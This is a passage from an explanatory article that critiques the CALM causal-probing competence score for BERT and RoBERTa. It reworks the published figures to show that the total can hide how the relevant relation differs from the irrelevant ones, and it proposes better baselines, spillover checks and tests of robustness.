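CALM can therefore test combinations of values that no available sentence has. Davies and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to predict how a model behaves when familiar correlations no longer hold. If plural subjects almost always came with plural nearest nouns in the data, a probe-based intervention could still set the subject to plural and the nearest noun to singular.

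They also acknowledge that the model's hidden states may have no region corresponding to the combination. This is a concern for the 14 relations, because exactly one relation has the value 1 in each prompt in the data. After do(IsA = 0), all 14 are 0, and no prompt in the dataset is like that. But in agreement, every combination of two numbers occurs in ordinary English and a swap can supply any of them, so CALM's extra freedom adds little for that task.

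The two measures also differ in how much they reward a model for keeping its output unchanged. The correct output is unchanged in only two of the six agreement swaps used earlier to explain IIA, compared with 13 of the 14 interventions on each prompt in CALM's experiment.

### The results for BERT and RoBERTa

Davies and colleagues randomly split each task's prompts into 80% for training the probes, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for the test. They edited the hidden state at [MASK] in the last layer using FGSM, the one-step gradient method, with ε = 0.1. They trained the probes ten times from different random starting points and averaged the scores.

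| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.3099 | 0.3094 |
| Tasks with the higher accuracy | 8 | 6 |
| Average competence score | 0.381 | 0.334 |
| Tasks with the higher competence score | 12 | 2 |

RoBERTa had the higher competence score only on HasSubevent (what happens during an activity) and MotivatedByGoal (why someone does something). It was also substantially more accurate on those two tasks.

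To test whether competence is correlated with accuracy, Davies and colleagues calculated the difference between the two models on each of 14 tasks, once for accuracy and once for competence. The rank correlation between these differences was 0.508 (p = 0.064). In an earlier version of the paper, they call this near statistical significance, while in their short summary they call competence "predictive of relative task performance". With only 14 tasks, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.82, so the true correlation could be strong or absent.

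Based on the counts in the table, choosing the model with the higher competence score would have picked the more accurate one on 10 of the 14 tasks, assuming no ties. Always choosing BERT would have picked it on 8, and a coin toss would get at least 10 right about 9% of the time. The score is worth following up because it uses no correct answers, so it could help compare models on tasks without labelled data. But these results aren't yet a reason to rely on it. On average over all tasks, BERT's higher competence came with almost no advantage in accuracy.

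The published range for each score covers only the differences between the ten probe runs, not the choice of test prompts. The test set for IsA has only about 200 prompts. Resampling the prompts would show how much of BERT's lead could be due to that choice.

### What the total can hide

Davies and colleagues compare BERT and RoBERTa with an imaginary model whose predictions change completely after every intervention. That is the correct response for the causal relation and the wrong one for the other 13, so the imaginary model scores 1/14, or 0.071. BERT and RoBERTa score higher on every task. Davies and colleagues conclude that both models distinguish causal from environmental properties to some degree, and that their behaviour depends more on the relevant relation than on spurious word associations.

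The total score does not support this conclusion. The paper does not make the following calculation, but it needs only the published averages. Let c be the average share of words that change after the intervention on the causal relation, and e the average share that stay the same after the other 13. Then:

score = (c + 13e) / 14

A model whose predictions never change has c = 0 and e = 1 and scores 13/14, or 0.929. That is far higher than the scores of both BERT and RoBERTa, even though such a model distinguishes between the relations no better than one whose predictions always change.

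For BERT, c + 13e = 14 × 0.381 = 5.33. Since c must lie between 0 and 1, this leaves little room for e:

| | Score | e if c = 0 | e if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.381 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa | 0.334 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Whatever the value of c, between 59% and 67% of BERT's top words changed when the intervention targeted a supposedly irrelevant relation. For RoBERTa, the figure was between 64% and 72%.

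The total gives almost no information about c, the part that concerns the relation the task depends on. BERT would get exactly 0.381 if every intervention, whatever the relation, changed 64% of its words, and RoBERTa would get 0.334 if every intervention changed 69%. A model that doesn't distinguish between the 14 relations could therefore get either score.

Davies and colleagues suggest using the score to search for the graph that best explains a model's behaviour, and the same arithmetic affects this search. A graph in which all 14 relations determine the answer would require every prediction to change, and BERT would score (c + 13(1 − e)) / 14 against it. This is between 0.55 and 0.69, well above its 0.381 against the intended graph, so the search would rank the graph with all 14 relations above the intended one.

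The score also depends heavily on the intervention strength, ε. At ε = 0, every model scores 0.929. Below ε = 0.1, where few predictions changed, both models would probably have scored close to 0.929 and appeared highly competent.

If c is the same for BERT and RoBERTa, BERT's whole lead comes from keeping about 5 percentage points more of its words after irrelevant interventions. BERT may rely less on irrelevant relations, or a change of 0.1 may be smaller relative to the usual variation in BERT's hidden states than to that in RoBERTa's. RoBERTa's lower score on 12 of 14 tasks fits both explanations.

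A competence score that depends mostly on the stability of a model's predictions can rise even as the model gets worse. In a 2026 experiment, *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* switched off selected attention heads in Qwen3-8B and compared its answers to two equivalent versions of each problem. The share of pairs with matching answers rose from 81.0% to 93.0%, but accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original version and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the equivalent one.

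### Lexical associations or spillover?

Davies and colleagues suspect that e is low because the models rely on lexical associations. In "A laser is a [MASK] which creates coherent light", a model might favour words that often occur near "light", whether or not they name a category that includes lasers. If the probe for another relation picks up these associations, disturbing them will change the prediction.

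The other explanation is spillover, where an intervention on PartOf also damages the IsA relation. A perfectly competent model (c = 1) should then change its prediction, because the relation it depends on has changed. It would get BERT's exact score if the irrelevant interventions destroyed the relevant relation two times out of three.

Spillover on that scale is plausible. In the agreement experiment by Canby and colleagues, FGSM had a selectivity of only 0.40 in BERT's last layer, at nearly the same strength (ε = 0.112). Selectivity may differ for relations between words, which involve other probes and data, but these relations are probably harder to separate than the grammatical numbers of two nouns. One version of the CALM paper describes the representations behind the tasks as "highly entangled".

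Davies and colleagues' probe training gives another reason to suspect spillover. For each prompt, they paired the hidden state at [MASK] with that of the correct word as a positive example. For the negative example, they replaced the correct word with an incorrect one, taken from the answers to other prompts for the same relation. A probe can distinguish these pairs by whether the word fits the gap, without representing the relation itself.

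This would be easy in the last layer, where the [MASK] state is close to the model's guess at the missing word. If all 14 probes learned it, they would be nearly the same probe. Each intervention would push the hidden state away from the word that fits, so the predictions would change whichever relation the researcher meant to target. Researchers could check this by testing each probe on the other relations. For example, if a PartOf probe also separates correct from incorrect hypernyms, it is not specific to PartOf.

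The interventions themselves are also a problem. In an IsA prompt, the other 13 relations already have the value 0, so a perfect do(PartOf = 0) would leave the hidden state unchanged. The prediction would then stay the same even in a model that relied entirely on shortcuts, so a high e would be weak evidence against them. FGSM still changes the hidden state, because it takes a step of size ε even if the probe's output is already correct. A low e may therefore reflect this unnecessary change.

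CALM's general definition allows a better test. Researchers could set an irrelevant relation to 1 instead of 0, so that the intervention has something to change. Or they could choose an environmental property that already has two ordinary values, such as the grammatical number of the prompt. Intervening on number would test whether that feature of the hidden state causes BERT's lower accuracy on plural prompts like "Robins are [MASK]".

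### Other ways to combine the same results

Reporting c and e separately costs nothing and solves the worst problem, since a reader can see whether the relevant relation had any more effect than the others. If researchers also want a single number, they can use the equal-weight mean, (c + e)/2, or the harmonic mean, 2ce/(c + e). Here are both for some imaginary models and for three pairs of values that would give BERT its published score:

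| | c | e | Published formula | Equal-weight mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly competent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always changes | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Never changes | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Half of the words change every time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| BERT, lowest possible c | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| BERT, every relation has the same effect | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
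| BERT, highest possible c | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With the equal-weight mean, any model that responds equally to all the relations scores 0.5. A score above 0.5 means that the relevant relation had more effect than the average irrelevant one. BERT's score could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.67, so the published total doesn't even show whether it is above 0.5.

The harmonic mean penalises a model that does well on only one of the two measures, just as it penalises one-sided interventions in the reliability score. But for competence it has no fixed chance level, because a model that responds equally to all the relations can score anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how many of its predictions change. A score of 0.46 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing c and e. The equal-weight mean is better for testing whether a model distinguishes the relevant relation, though it doesn't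 remove the effects of spillover.

#### Baselines from other interventions

The paper's baseline of 0.071 assumes that every word changes after every intervention. But when the model can choose only from the task's answers, some original words will return by chance. If a task had 50 possible answers, ten random answers would include two of the original top ten on average. Averaged over k from 1 to 10, a model that answered randomly after each intervention would keep 11% of its words and score 0.17, more than twice the baseline.

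A baseline from actual interventions would be more informative. Researchers could randomly move every entry of BERT's hidden state up or down by 0.1 and measure how many words stay the same. Suppose BERT's real values are c = 0.64 and e = 0.36. If 90% of the words stay the same after a random change, the interventions on irrelevant relations change far more words than noise does, and the probes must have found directions that matter for the prediction. If only 40% stay the same, most of the effect comes from disturbing the hidden state in any direction.

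Random changes are a lenient baseline, because a random direction overlaps little with the few directions that matter most to the output. A stricter baseline would run FGSM on probes trained with shuffled labels. These interventions would also follow a gradient, but one that carries no information about a relation. If they change nearly as many predictions as the real interventions, neither c nor 1 − e is evidence that the model uses a particular relation.

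In one version of the paper, Davies and colleagues describe another control, which uses two collections of hypernym prompts. LAMA's IsA task has prompts with helpful context such as "creates coherent light", while HyperLex has about 1,200 word pairs and supplies only a bare prompt like "A cat is a type of [MASK]". An intervention learned from one collection should affect the other more than it affects a task that depends on a different relation. If it doesn't, they write, the interventions are probably too imprecise or too damaging to support strong causal conclusions. By the same standard, a score on the 14 relations should not count as evidence of competence if c is no larger than 1 − e.

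#### Selectivity beside the score

None of these formulas can separate lexical associations from spillover, because both lower e in the same way. To separate them, researchers need to know what each intervention did to the relevant relation, which a validation probe can estimate.

Suppose that 1,000 interventions on irrelevant relations change the top word 640 times, so e = 0.36 for k = 1. The validation probe finds that 600 of the interventions also damaged the IsA relation and 400 left it intact. The 640 changes could be distributed in very different ways:

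| | Changes among the 600 that damaged IsA | Changes among the 400 that did not | e for the 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly spillover | 560 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Mostly other dependence | 384 | 256 | 0.36 |

In the top row, predictions rarely change unless the relevant relation changes, which is how a fairly competent model should behave. In the bottom row, predictions change as often when the relation is intact as when it changes, which is much better evidence that the model relies on something it should ignore.

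This comparison assumes that the 400 clean interventions were as strong as the others. If they left IsA intact only because they barely changed anything, the high e in the top row would be misleading. Researchers should also check how completely each group changed the relation it targeted.

Davies and colleagues now recommend choosing ε based on the balance between completeness and selectivity. They also suggest two ways to reduce spillover. One penalizes the intervention whenever it changes the output of the probes for other relations. The other uses interval bound propagation, a method for calculating how much a network's output can change, to keep the hidden state in a region where those outputs stay the same. These methods could raise selectivity considerably, but researchers would need separate validation probes to check them.

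### Does the score predict failure?

The main reason to measure competence is to predict how a model will behave when its usual cues stop working. Davies and colleagues think a model with a high score on one task will likely be robust to changes in wording on other tasks that depend on the same properties, but they leave this question to future research.

They argue that the score explains the older finding that BERT's hypernym predictions depend on the wording of the prompt. They say partial competence lets BERT succeed when the prompt suits it, and lexical associations make it fail when the wording changes. This explanation is reasonable, but the finding came before the score, so the score did not predict it. A low score caused mostly by spillover would fit the finding equally well.

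*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) provides more general evidence that what happens inside a model can help predict its behaviour on data unlike the data it has seen. This supports the idea behind CALM, but not this particular way of scoring competence.

Researchers could test the score on data like that in *Caliper* (2026), which changes the words in questions about cause and effect but keeps the causal structure the same. The study covers nine instruction-tuned models, with 3.8 billion to 671 billion parameters, and three benchmarks. The gap in performance between the original and changed questions was concentrated in questions about the average effect of a treatment, and three changes to the prompt did not remove it. The gap shrank sharply on a subset of questions with made-up words, where changing the words removes no familiar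 associations. *Caliper* concludes that the reported accuracies are a better measure of memorised word associations than of causal reasoning.

A useful competence score should predict which models have the largest gap. One way to test this would be:

1. Choose at least a dozen models whose hidden states are accessible, with similar accuracy on the original questions.
2. Measure c, e and selectivity using only the original questions.
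3. Record a prediction of how much accuracy each model will lose when the words change.
4. Measure the actual losses.
5. Check whether the competence results predict them better than the original accuracy does.

BERT and RoBERTa would be a good first pair because their average accuracy is almost identical. If their scores reflect real competence, RoBERTa should lose more accuracy when the prompts change. But a single pair has a 50% chance of matching the prediction even if the score is worthless, so the test needs many more models.

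If researchers already know how the wording might change and have the correct answers, they can test the model on the new wording directly, which is simpler than computing a competence score. The score would be most useful when they lack those answers or can't list the likely changes in advance.

### Newer models

There appear to be no published CALM scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. The computation required is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since one full run of the original experiment, including all 14 probes and their interventions, took less than an hour on a single GeForce GTX 1080, a gaming graphics card. Larger models would need better hardware, but the probes are small and the model needs no further training.

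Researchers need access to the hidden states, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. They would also have to adapt the method to models that predict the next word. The hidden state at the end of the prompt could replace the one at [MASK], but answers longer than one token would need a measure of similarity other than the overlap of single words.

Recent work uses parts of the framework. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* uses the distinction between causal and environmental properties to score its interventions. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* instead measures competence from the model's answers alone. It states the competence being tested, generates problems of controlled difficulty, checks that each reworded problem has the same correct answer as the original, and reports where the model still answers correctly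 after the rewording.

The result is a profile across levels of difficulty, which distinguishes a model that is right on both versions from one that gives the same wrong answer twice. CALM's computed score can't make that distinction because it doesn't use the correct answer. But a profile of answers can't show which part of the hidden state produced them. The two methods would work well together because the profile shows where a model fails, and c, e and selectivity help explain why.
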